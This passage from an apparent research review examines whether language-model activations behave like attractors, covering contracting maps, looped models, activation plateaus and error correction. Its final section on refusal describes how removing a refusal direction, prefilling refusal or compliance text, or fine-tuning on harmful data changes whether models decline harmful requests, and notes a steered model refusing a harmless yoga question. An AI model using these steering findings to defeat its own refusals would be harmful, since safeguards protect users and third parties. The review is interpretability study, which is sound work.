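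The patterns that attention retrieves come from the context. Attention can retrieve a character description from the system prompt at every token, but only while the prompt is there. The retrieval step has attractors, but any persistence they would give a persona depends on the input.

### Concepts as fixed points of a contracting map

A contracting map shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor each time it is applied. For example, the rule v → 0.5v + 1 halves all distances, and repeating it moves every starting number towards 2. Chytas and Singh attribute this behaviour to a model's layers in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*.

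Chytas and Singh gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds (Harry Potter, *The Lord of the Rings*, Narnia and *Star Wars*). At layer 24, the prompts formed four clear groups. They define a concept's attractor as the average activation of its prompts at the layer that best separates the concepts, which was layer 19 for programming languages. When they converted the average for the Harry Potter prompts into words, the top results included "Hogwarts" and "wizard", but also the pound sign, which was not in the prompts.

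These measurements establish clusters, but they don't test contraction. Chytas and Singh fitted a map of the form

φ(v) = M·v + t

to each concept, choosing the matrix M, the vector t and the number of repetitions that best carried the activations from layer 0 to the chosen layer. The procedure allowed only contracting maps, so the result was bound to contract. A good fit is also easy to get. If M is zero, the map ignores its input and always returns t. Setting t to the concept's average then makes every prediction correct to within the spread of the cluster.

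The fitted maps also can't explain how one model sorts prompts into several basins, as a theory of competing personas would need to. A contracting map has one attractor, and its basin is the whole space, so the Harry Potter map would carry a *Star Wars* prompt to the Harry Potter attractor as well. To apply the right map, one must already know which concept the prompt is about.

The averages are still useful for steering. Subtracting the average activation for toxic text at layer 16 reduced the toxicity score of the model's output from 71.6 to 37.7. But Chytas and Singh subtracted it at every token, so this doesn't show what the activations would do once the subtraction stopped.

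### Models that repeat the same layers

A looped model repeats a block of layers. Huginn-0125 has two layers that encode the text, a block of four that typically runs 32 times, and two that produce the prediction. On every pass, the block receives its previous output and the original encoding of the text, an arrangement called input injection. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point in such a model as the end of its reasoning, because further passes leave the block's output unchanged.

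Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn's block 128 times and tracked the vector for each token. Many vectors converged to a fixed point. Others, such as the vector for "3" in a maths problem, went into orbits, and a few drifted steadily in one direction. When the researchers restarted the block from different random states, the same fixed points, orbits and drifts appeared. This convergence from different starts is much more direct evidence of attractors than clusters of activations are.

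Convergence to a fixed point also seems to be usual in some looped models. Blayney and colleagues examined four and found that three converged quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In the models that converge, each layer of the repeated block has its own fixed point, so the vector follows the same closed path on every pass. On a set of maths problems, about 99.98% of Huginn's tokens reached a fixed point.

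In that experiment, the share of tokens that failed to reach a fixed point rose to 0.14% when a long system prompt described the model as a careful and curious assistant named Huginn. Padding of the same length raised it only to 0.05%, so length alone probably doesn't explain the increase. The exact figures depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by eye. The result also concerns how the model processes individual tokens, so it doesn't show whether the persona itself is stable.

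The reason these models converge matters more. For some of them, one pass has the form

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + (nonlinear terms)

where x is the vector in the loop and e is the encoding of the text. The spectral radius of A is the factor by which A alone eventually shrinks or grows a disturbance on each pass. In a version of Llama that researchers had converted into a looped model, it was 0.48. Without input injection, A is the identity and the factor is 1, so this part of the update removes nothing. When Blayney and colleagues took input injection out of models with random weights, every design they tried became unstable.

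They also trained small models with the factor set directly. At 0.25, the model stayed stable well beyond the number of passes used in training. At 1.0, its vectors kept growing and its predictions got worse. This is good evidence that the factor controls stability, at least in models of this size.

Without its nonlinear terms, a looped model is close to the weak tanh rule with a constant input. The rule x → 0.48x + e settles at about 1.9e, a point that the text determines. The Huginn restarts are consistent with this, since different starts led to the same behaviour for a given text, with no sign of two competing basins. Other looped models may differ. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) describes Equilibrium Reasoners, a model whose developers trained it to have attractors at valid solutions and used several starting states to explore their basins.

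Park and Rusch also ran the push-and-release test that the other studies lack, on two models that solve puzzles rather than write text. Near a solution, the state of these models often oscillates as it settles. They kept, halved or removed the oscillating part once, then let the model run normally. The state then moved closely in line with what they had calculated from the slope of the update at the fixed point. Removing the oscillating part also made the state settle sooner without changing the answer.

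The time to settle depends on the factor r by which the slowest disturbance shrinks on each pass. Reducing it to a fraction δ of its size takes about

log(1/δ) / −log(r)

passes. To get down to 1% takes 7 passes if r is 0.5, but 44 if r is 0.9. An attractor with a slow direction can therefore look like a drift to anyone who stops after 30 passes. The oscillation was not simply a defect, though. In one of the models, suppressing it before the answer had stabilised made performance worse.

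Even a true fixed point in Huginn normally lasts for only one token, because the model starts the next token from a new random state. Anything that carries over between tokens must do so through the text and the cache. When Geiping and colleagues instead started each token from the previous token's final state, the model converged only one or two passes sooner.

### The gap between these results and personas

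Transformers can provably have attractors, and looped models provide working examples. But none of these results concerns a persona or a goal. They describe the convergence of the set of tokens in a prompt, a query in one layer, or the vector for one token. A persona would have to return to its earlier state after a disturbance, over thousands of tokens and through the text that the model writes. The theorems don't cover that feedback loop. It also depends on the trained weights, which most of the theorems replace with something simpler.

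A more modest prediction, which is easier to test on ordinary models, is that a network that computes with more features than it has dimensions should correct small errors in its activations as they pass through the layers.

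## Perturbing activations within one forward pass

Researchers commonly assume that language models store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property the model represents, such as "this text is in French", and each has its own direction in activation space. A model with 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles.

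Superposition causes interference between features. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with an inactive feature add up to roughly √100 × 0.016 = 0.16, although that feature's value should be 0. This noise would be manageable in one layer, but it accumulates when every layer computes new features from noisy old ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from a theoretical argument that a network can compute in superposition only if it removes this noise while keeping the real features. In the example, it should reduce 0.16 to 0 and leave 1 unchanged. A small push to an activation should then hardly affect the later layers unless it exceeds some threshold, beyond which the effect should be large.

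### Plateaus and stable regions

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took the activation of a text's last token near the start of GPT-2 small, rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length, and ran the remaining layers. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Researchers now call this range of little change an activation plateau. It did not appear when the rotation started from a random vector instead of a real activation.

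The post warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, since GPT-2 may behave oddly on activations unlike any it normally produces. A reader added that plateaus should appear even without superposition, as long as the model works correctly and represents concepts as directions. So plateaus are consistent with the theory of error correction, but other explanations could also account for them.

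Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between two real activations instead. They ran two prompts, A and B, and replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with the mixture

A + α(B − A)

where α rises from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, jumped partway through, and then stayed close to that of the second. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed gradually. Janiak and colleagues infer that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions and that the other two share one.

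Janiak and colleagues then tried 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights had no jump, so training creates the regions. In informal checks on other model families, they saw similar results in all but Gemma, Google's family of open models. That exception may depend on the method, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations.

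A flat output doesn't yet mean that anything returns. The disturbance could travel through the whole network intact, with the last layers merely ignoring it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, checked this by repeating the interpolation in GPT-2 Large and recording every layer on the way. They described each intermediate activation x by its relative distance

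‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where A and B are now the two undisturbed activations at the same layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them. Points that began evenly spaced soon bunched up near the two ends, much as evenly spaced starting values bunch up near ±0.96 under the strong tanh rule. How flat the plateaus became depended mostly on how many layers lay between the push and the measurement.

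Shinkle and Heimersheim also traced the effect to the feed-forward part of each layer. The plateaus disappeared entirely when they held the feed-forward output constant, but changed little when they held the attention output constant.

This is better evidence of convergence, though they point out a limitation of the measure. A point at distances 1 and 9 from the two ends scores 0.1, as does a point at distances 10 and 90, so bunching in relative distance doesn't necessarily mean that an activation has come close to either end.

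### Moving an activation and following it

In 2025, Fernando and Guitchounts reported attractor-like dynamics in Llama 3.1 8B, based on a more drastic test. They found the two dimensions along which activations vary most and laid a grid, typically 10 by 10 points, over the plane those dimensions define. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activation with each grid point in turn and tracked how it changed over the next six layers.

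Activations replaced at layer 7, 15 or 23 moved back towards their usual path. Those replaced at layer 0 often ended up far away, and those replaced at layer 31 scattered even more widely. The abstract places the attractor-like dynamics in the "lower layers", but the lowest layer showed no recovery, and layer 23 is well into the upper half of a 32-layer model. The failure to recover at layer 31 probably means little, since hardly any layers remained to correct the displacement.

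The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of whether activations return to their usual path. It used one prompt, a line spoken by the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each replacement also removed almost all the information specific to that prompt, because it chose a point in a two-dimensional plane and set the other 4,094 dimensions to their average values. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the return in the same plane, so an activation could rejoin the usual path in that plane and still differ in other dimensions. Attention may also have supplied the same information from the prompt's other tokens at every later layer, which would be input-driven stability. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that such large jumps may not reveal how a model responds to subtler changes.

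### A circle through several layers

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) has the most detailed measurements so far. The researchers sent a whole circle of activations through a block of layers, rather than moving an activation to a few new places, and measured where the layers stretched the circle.

The circle is centred on the origin and passes through an activation x. Let x̂ be x rescaled to length 1, and let u be a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. The points on the circle are

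γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (u·sin θ + x̂·cos θ)

At θ = 0 the point is x itself, at 90° it has turned fully into the direction u, and at 180° it is −x. Every point has the same length as x, so only the direction changes. If f stands for the block of layers, the circle comes out as the curve

η(θ) = f(γ(θ))

The speed ‖dη/dθ‖ measures how far the output moves per small step in θ. A high speed means the layers have spread neighbouring points apart. Finlayson and colleagues call a stretch of the circle a basin when its speed is low, meaning that neighbouring points have stayed closer together there than on the rest of the circle.

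Speed was low around a real activation and peaked at about 90° on either side, which is the same plateau pattern as before. A single circle of this kind did not distinguish real activations from artificial ones. The difference appeared when the researchers drew a circle through two activations and sent it through several layers. Two real activations each lay in a separate low-speed basin, with a high-speed barrier between them.

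The comparison with artificial activations is the strongest part of the paper. The researchers made "Gaussian" activations by sampling from a normal distribution with the same averages and correlations as real ones. They made "shuffled" activations by randomly swapping the values of each coordinate among real activations. Both kinds lay in a region of low speed, but two of these activations usually shared one basin, with no barrier between them.

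The researchers measured how well barrier height alone distinguishes real pairs from artificial ones. They used the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real pair has a higher barrier than a randomly chosen artificial pair. Chance is 0.5, and the scores ranged from 0.938 for Gaussian activations in Qwen 3 8B to 0.996 for shuffled ones in OLMo 3 7B. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, by Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), had already reported that activations assembled from the directions of a sparse autoencoder lack the plateaus of real ones. Trained layers therefore seem to treat real activations differently from vectors that merely share their statistics.

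There is also some evidence that later layers correct artificial activations. Real activations generally grow in length from layer to layer, whereas Gaussian and shuffled ones shrank at many layers when first inserted. After passing through more layers, the artificial activations grew at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement into the region where real activations lie. That is reasonable, but a normal growth rate doesn't show which real activation, if any, the artificial one came to resemble.

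The barriers alone are also weak evidence about personas. The pairs came from random positions in random documents, so two activations could differ in topic, grammar or the next word, and any of these differences might put a barrier between them. A persona would have to correspond to a region shared by thousands of activations that differ in all those respects.

### Steering from English to Chinese

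Languages come closer to that, because activations with very different content can share a language. Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama's activations at layer 16 over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek. The difference between two averages gave a direction from one language to another. When they replaced the circle with a sphere that included two of these directions, they saw three basins, one for each language. The English basin was the largest. Each activation they plotted lay in the basin of its own language.

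Moving an English activation along the Chinese direction switched the model's most likely next token from English to Chinese at the boundary between the basins. This result motivated an adaptive way to choose steering strength, since a fixed strength may stop short of the Chinese basin for one token and overshoot it for another. The adaptive method computes the speed profile for each token and moves the activation to the deepest low-speed point in the Chinese direction, up to a maximum strength. If the only other basin is in the opposite direction, the output is usually already Chinese, and the method leaves the activation unchanged.

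The test used 10,000 tokens from English Wikipedia and 10,000 from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The researchers had tuned the fixed strength on a separate set of Wikipedia tokens. The table gives the shares of most likely next tokens that were in Chinese script and in another script. The rest, such as punctuation, belonged to no particular language.

| Strength of steering | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other script | FineWeb: Chinese | FineWeb: other script |
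|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Adaptive steering beat steering at a tuned fixed strength by 1 percentage point on Wikipedia and about 3 points on FineWeb. The gain is statistically significant but much smaller than the gain from tuning the fixed strength. On Wikipedia, the adaptive method was still 10 points short of the best possible result. The paper's headline figures, a 19% reduction in non-Chinese tokens and a 4% increase in Chinese ones, are relative changes on FineWeb.

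The position of the basins therefore carries some information about what the model will write, but the result doesn't show that the basins hold activations in place. The speed is high wherever the output changes quickly, so a low-speed point on the Chinese side is a point well away from the switch between languages. Steering towards that point would help even if no layer corrected perturbations. The test also ends when the model chooses the next token, so it doesn't show whether the model would continue in Chinese once the steering stopped.

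### Whether low stretching amounts to contraction

In a true attractor, nearby states get closer together. A low speed in the circle experiment doesn't guarantee this, because Finlayson and colleagues mainly compare regions of the circle with one another.

Suppose x has length 10, so the input moves along the circle at a constant 10 units per radian, and the output speed is 12 near x and 40 at 90°. The plot has a clear basin at x, even though the layers have moved neighbouring points there further apart by a factor of 1.2. Distances would shrink only if the output speed were below 10.

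The angle between neighbouring points can shrink even when the distance between them grows. If the same layers lengthen x from 10 to 15, the angle falls to 12/15, or 80%, of its original size. A transformer layer normally rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so a smaller angle may well count as correction despite the greater distance. Anyone claiming contraction therefore has to specify whether the distance or the angle shrinks.

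Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) took more direct measurements in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, calculating the Jacobian of every layer in three models. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a layer transforms a very small push, and its eigenvalues have the same role as the slope in the tanh example. A push along a direction with an eigenvalue of size 0.5 halves, and one with an eigenvalue of size 2 doubles. Expansion was least common in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, but even there between 17% and 30% of the eigenvalues had a size above 1, so pushes shrink along most directions and grow along a sizeable minority.

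This fits poorly with the hypothesis in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* that the layers act roughly like one contracting map applied repeatedly, since such a map doesn't amplify perturbations in any direction. Training doesn't seem to remove the growth. In the Pythia family of open models, Farid found that training makes each layer stretch perturbations more, although the directions that consecutive layers stretch also become less aligned.

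Even if every eigenvalue were below 1, a push could grow for a while before decaying. For example, the rule that turns the pair (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) has two eigenvalues of 0.5, but a push of (0, 1) becomes (10, 0.5), then (10, 0.25), before it starts to decay. A network with 32 layers may end before the decay starts. Fernando and Guitchounts found that this kind of coupling, in which one direction feeds into another, is strong in trained models.

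They also multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers together to measure how a perturbation at the bottom of the network changes activations at the top. In Llama, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, so perturbations in 4,096 directions produce changes in only about seven. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. Effective rank measures how many directions carry the response, not how large the response is, so a low value doesn't by itself show convergence. A network that multiplied seven directions by 1,000 and left the other 4,089 unchanged would also have an effective rank of about seven, without shrinking any perturbation.

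Fernando and Guitchounts calculated these Jacobians for a single token with no preceding context. Finlayson and colleagues also removed the context in some experiments, leaving only the beginning-of-text token, because the correction seems to happen in the feed-forward part of the layers. Their results on activation length were similar when they kept the context.

Removing the context helps test for attractors because, with no earlier tokens to read, attention can't restore an activation by supplying the original information again, so any correction must come from the weights. But a system prompt also influences the current token through attention, as does a displaced token the later ones. An experiment without context therefore can't show whether the context would pull a displaced activation back, or whether the displacement would spread to later tokens. Apart from one demonstration with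 refusals, Finlayson and colleagues followed each disturbance only within the token where they introduced it.

### Layers that reverse each other

Some correction happens within a single layer. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to cancel part of what the layer before it had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring additions was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. Unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically score within about 0.016 of zero, so −0.2 is a large effect. Layers further apart did not oppose each other.

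Because both additions might have depended on something earlier in the network, the researchers scaled one layer's addition to between zero and twice its normal size before the next layer received it. The next layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the size of the addition. When they removed the addition completely, the next layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing vector and partly replaced it, especially early in the network.

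This looks like a restoring force, but it acts only on disturbances in certain directions. Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's Jacobian to calculate that layer's response to the main components of each addition. The responses clustered around −1, where the layer cancels a component completely, and +0.5, where it makes the component 50% larger.

They suggest an explanation but did not test it. For example, at the last part of the number "1,808,202", one layer might write candidate features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might use the context to remove the wrong ones. Corrections per token do rise with position in the text, by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context. If the explanation is right, the correction is largely input-driven, because the context determines what the layers correct towards.

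This reversal can't explain plateaus in general, because Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, where Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions. Models may have more than one correction mechanism, or plateaus may not come from correction at all.

### Which directions the layers respond to

The theory of superposition predicts that an error-correcting network should resist a perturbation that mixes several features more than an equally large one along just one of them, because interference spreads thinly over many features while a real signal is concentrated in a few. This prediction is more specific than the existence of plateaus.

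Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by choosing two directions at a time. They rotated an activation in layer 2 towards one direction, towards the other, and towards mixtures of the two. For each, they recorded the angle at which the effect near the end of the network crossed a set threshold. They then fitted the model

response = F( w₁·|v₁|^p + w₂·|v₂|^p )

where v₁ and v₂ are the components of the push along the two directions, w₁ and w₂ allow for different sensitivities, and F is some function of the total.

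The exponent p describes how mixtures compare with pure directions. Suppose a push of size 1 along either direction is just enough to cross the threshold. An even mixture then has to have size

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This is exactly 1 when p = 2, so only the size of the push matters and neither direction is special. It approaches 1.41 as p grows without limit, which means each direction has its own independent threshold. With p = 2, the response also has no more special directions than the space has dimensions. A network in superposition needs more than that, so the theory requires p above 2.

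| Type of direction in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts: the average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 |
| The most active directions of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 |
| Directions found by searching for the largest effect | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 |
| Control: the average difference between unmatched prompts | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 |
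| Control: the directions of greatest variation | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 |
| Control: random directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 |

The most convincing comparison is between matched and unmatched prompts, because the two methods differ only in whether the prompts share a concept. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The result for concept directions also held in five other models.

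The effect is small, however. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a push along a single concept. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their concept directions only approximate the features the model uses. They support this with results from a small network whose features they knew exactly, where the true features gave exponents between 3 and 3.4, and directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them gave 2.3 to 2.6. Their argument is plausible, but they say the small network differs too much from a language model for its exact values to be strong evidence.

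They also mention another explanation for the plateaus. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, and the layers may map small departures back onto that surface. Most of the experiments so far would give much the same results under either explanation.

For personas, error correction of this kind may work against stability. Researchers often find persona directions the same way they find these concept directions, by subtracting one average activation from another. If a persona is a feature of the model, the layers should suppress random noise around it but respond readily to a push along its own direction, as with a line attractor. These studies did not measure p for a persona direction. But if the pattern holds, the layers would not correct a strong enough push towards a malicious persona, and any recovery would have to come from the context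 or from the tokens the model writes next.

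## Refusal and compliance as two candidate stable states

If a push along a concept's direction persists through the layers, it may move a model from one stable state to another. Refusal is a convenient test case because a chat model usually either answers a request or declines it, and researchers already know how to push it from one to the other.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. For each layer and token position, they calculated

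r = (average activation for harmful instructions) − (average activation for harmless instructions)

and kept the r that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions. Adding r to the activations at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers removed the component along r from every activation, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

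This is strong evidence that the direction causally affects refusal. But both interventions lasted for the whole response, so they don't show what a model does after they stop.

Later work has complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They found several that control refusal independently, as well as cones in which every direction does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although steering along any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that it is still unclear how many dimensions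 are needed to steer refusal.

Models also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* adds a question to each instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and tells the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction mostly left the answer at "No". The second result is a little ambiguous, since a refusal direction might itself promote words like "No". Still, the two directions clearly have different effects, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that they are close to perpendicular in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16.

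The link between a model's information about harmfulness and its refusals can change with the setting. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models with access to tools retain much of this information but have a different threshold for refusing.

A judgement of harm can also take many tokens to become a refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) pushed activations in Sarvam-30B, a multilingual reasoning model, along the harmfulness direction at layer 10. Within a single forward pass, the push made a refusal token about 5.5 times as likely when they read the prediction at that layer, but the increase had disappeared by the output. When they repeated the push at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. A random push of the same size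 produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

The fading looks like recovery from a small disturbance, but it may equally mean that the later layers don't use this direction at that token. Because the repeated push never stopped, this experiment doesn't test whether the effect persists after the push ends, either.

### Two regions in Llama 3 8B Instruct

Finlayson and colleagues also used their circular probe, which measures how much the layers stretch each part of activation space, to study refusal. They calculated a refusal direction for Llama 3 8B Instruct in much the same way as Arditi's team, then mapped the stretching around the activation of every token in a response.

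They compared three responses. The first answered "Why is the sky blue?", and its activations lay in a low-stretch region on the compliant side. Many of the maps also had a second, shallower region in the refusal direction. The second refused a request about poisoning someone, and its activations lay in a low-stretch region on the refusal side, often with a shallower one on the compliant side.

For the third, the researchers asked about the sky again but pushed the activation of the first response token into the refusal region. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens, which the researchers had not pushed, also tended to lie in the refusal region.

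This is closer to a test of switching than Arditi's experiment because the push covered only one token. But it used only two prompts, one harmless and one harmful, and showed a single switch from compliance to refusal. It gives no estimate of how often such a push works or how large it has to be.

The maps also changed after the push. Most had several low-stretch regions, arranged differently from those in the unsteered answer. Each token has its own map, which depends on the text before it. The model computed each later activation from a context that now contained the start of a refusal, so the activations did not simply stay in a fixed low-stretch region.

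### What a direction and a threshold can produce

A model can have two distinct behaviours without having two attractors. Suppose that the probability of refusing depends on the size s of a push along the refusal direction:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

Here b is the log-odds of refusal with no push, and a is how much each unit of push s adds to the log-odds. With b = −6 and a = 12, the model refuses 0.2% of the time when s is 0, half the time when s is 0.5 and 99.8% of the time when s is 1. If the model always picks the more likely option, it switches abruptly from compliance to refusal at s = 0.5. But the probability of refusal depends only on the current push, so the effect disappears when s returns to 0.

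The same formula can produce two low-stretch regions. The slope of the curve, a·P·(1 − P), is 3 at the threshold but only about 0.03 at s = 0 and s = 1. Measuring how quickly the output changes would therefore show two low-stretch regions separated by a barrier about a hundred times higher. Finlayson and colleagues measured later activations, not this probability, but a layer that computes a feature with a threshold would produce a similar pattern.

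Real responses to steering often follow such a curve. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the log-odds that a model's behaviour matched a persona changed linearly with steering strength. In *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which steered between short and long time horizons, the curve fitted with a median R² of 0.99999 across 468 fits. A high R² is easier to achieve when the switch is steep, since most of the points then lie near 0 or 1.

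Refusal may change less abruptly than other behaviours. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) steered models through single neurons and found sharp thresholds for changing the output language or the arithmetic operation, while refusal changed gradually. Each request could still have a sharp threshold, because averaging over requests with different thresholds produces a gradual curve.

The two explanations make different predictions:

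| Measurement | Direction with a threshold | Two attractors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal refusal score under a given push | One typical value, which shifts smoothly as the push grows | Two typical values with a gap between them, over a range of pushes |
| Push at which behaviour switches | The same from either side | Higher when starting from compliance than from refusal |
| Behaviour after the push ends | Returns to what it was | Stays switched if the push was large enough |

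### The gap between two values

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, activations at the last token of the prompt formed two clusters, depending on whether the model went on to refuse or accept the request. Harmful requests that the model accepted fell among the other accepted requests, so the clusters did not just reflect the content of the prompts. But the analysis assigned each request to one cluster or the other, so it doesn't settle whether there was a gap between them.

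*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that when models were steered away from the topic of a question, responses near the threshold were either mostly on topic or completely derailed. This suggests two stable states, but a threshold alone can also split the scores into two groups when whole responses are scored. If the model is equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry" and then continues accordingly, nearly every response will be a clear answer or a clear refusal. A better test would measure the refusal score before the first word of the response, for many requests of intermediate harmfulness, while increasing the steering strength in small steps.

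### Hysteresis

Hysteresis means that the point at which a system switches depends on the state it started in. The strong tanh rule has it once there is an outside input u:

x(t+1) = tanh(2·x(t) + u)

If the state starts near −0.96 and u rises slowly, the state stays negative until u passes 0.53, then jumps to a positive value. When u falls again, the state stays positive until u drops below −0.53. Between those two values of u, the state can be negative or positive, depending on its history. Under the weak rule, with 0.5 in place of 2, there is one stable state for every u, and it changes sign at u = 0 whether u is rising or falling.

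For refusal, u would be the size of the push. An experimenter would raise it while the model writes, note where answers turn into refusals, then lower it and note where they turn back. The sweep has to span more than one forward pass, because within a single pass the same context and push give the same activations, whatever the experimenter tried before. None of the refusal experiments described above included such a sweep.

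Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because a system that merely reacts slowly also switches late in both directions, which can look like hysteresis. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent an external emotional state and measured the area between its falling and rising paths. The area was zero without memory and 4.36 when the state persisted from step to step. A slower sweep can distinguish lag from two stable states, because the loop caused by lag shrinks towards zero, whereas the strong tanh rule still switches at 0.53 and −0.53.

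The delays Liu measured don't show whether the neuron that switches output from English to Chinese has hysteresis. As the push fell towards the threshold, the time before Chinese appeared rose from 1 token to 96. Liu interprets this as a sign of a continuous transition, which would be indirect evidence against hysteresis. But long delays also occur near a threshold with hysteresis. In the strong tanh rule, for example, a state that starts near −0.96 takes 9 steps to become positive when u is 0.633 and roughly 35 when u is 0.543. Only a sweep of the push in both directions would distinguish between the two explanations.

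*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) proves that two attractors coexist in a language model under artificial conditions. Jones replaced each chosen token with a weighted average of all the possible next tokens and fed that back into Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. At each step, the model's input was a fixed prompt and only the latest average. At one combination of temperature and steering strength, the loop has an attracting cycle of two steps and another of three, so the starting state can determine where it ends up. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary generation, where the model samples whole tokens and the context grows, and the two cycles don't correspond to refusal and compliance.

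### Persistence, and the text already written

Finlayson and colleagues came closer to testing persistence than to testing the other two predictions, since the refusal continued after their one-token push. But a model that has started writing a refusal usually finishes it, which could also explain this result.

Even models without safety training tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse. Llama 2 7B produced harmful responses to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma 7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The opening words were enough to change what followed, without any steering along a refusal direction.

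The opening words have a weaker effect on harmless requests, which are more like the question about the sky. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) includes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B had to begin with a sentence of refusal. Refusals rose from 10% to 29% on one set of harmless prompts and from 12% to 60% on another, so in many cases the model still answered. The text could not be the whole explanation if a push into the refusal region produced lasting refusals much more often than the same opening words alone, but Finlayson and colleagues did not make that comparison.

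Liu tested whether text alone could sustain a switch from English to Chinese. After the push ended, the output stayed in Chinese for 83–100% of prompts. But when Liu supplied a Chinese opening without any push, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when the opening was in English. Liu concludes that the persistence came from the text, not from a state that the neuron maintained. The switch from addition to multiplication lasted in only 8–33% of cases after the push ended. Liu also reports that refusal returned in one model when a push against it ended early.

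How strongly the preceding text influences whether a model refuses also depends on the model's weights. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a coding model fine-tuned on harmful examples. On 68 harmful requests, its initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, but it produced harmful content for 52 of them. Refusals also vary in how long they last across conversation turns. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), the share of refusals that later gave way ranged from 10% or less in some models to 60% in another.

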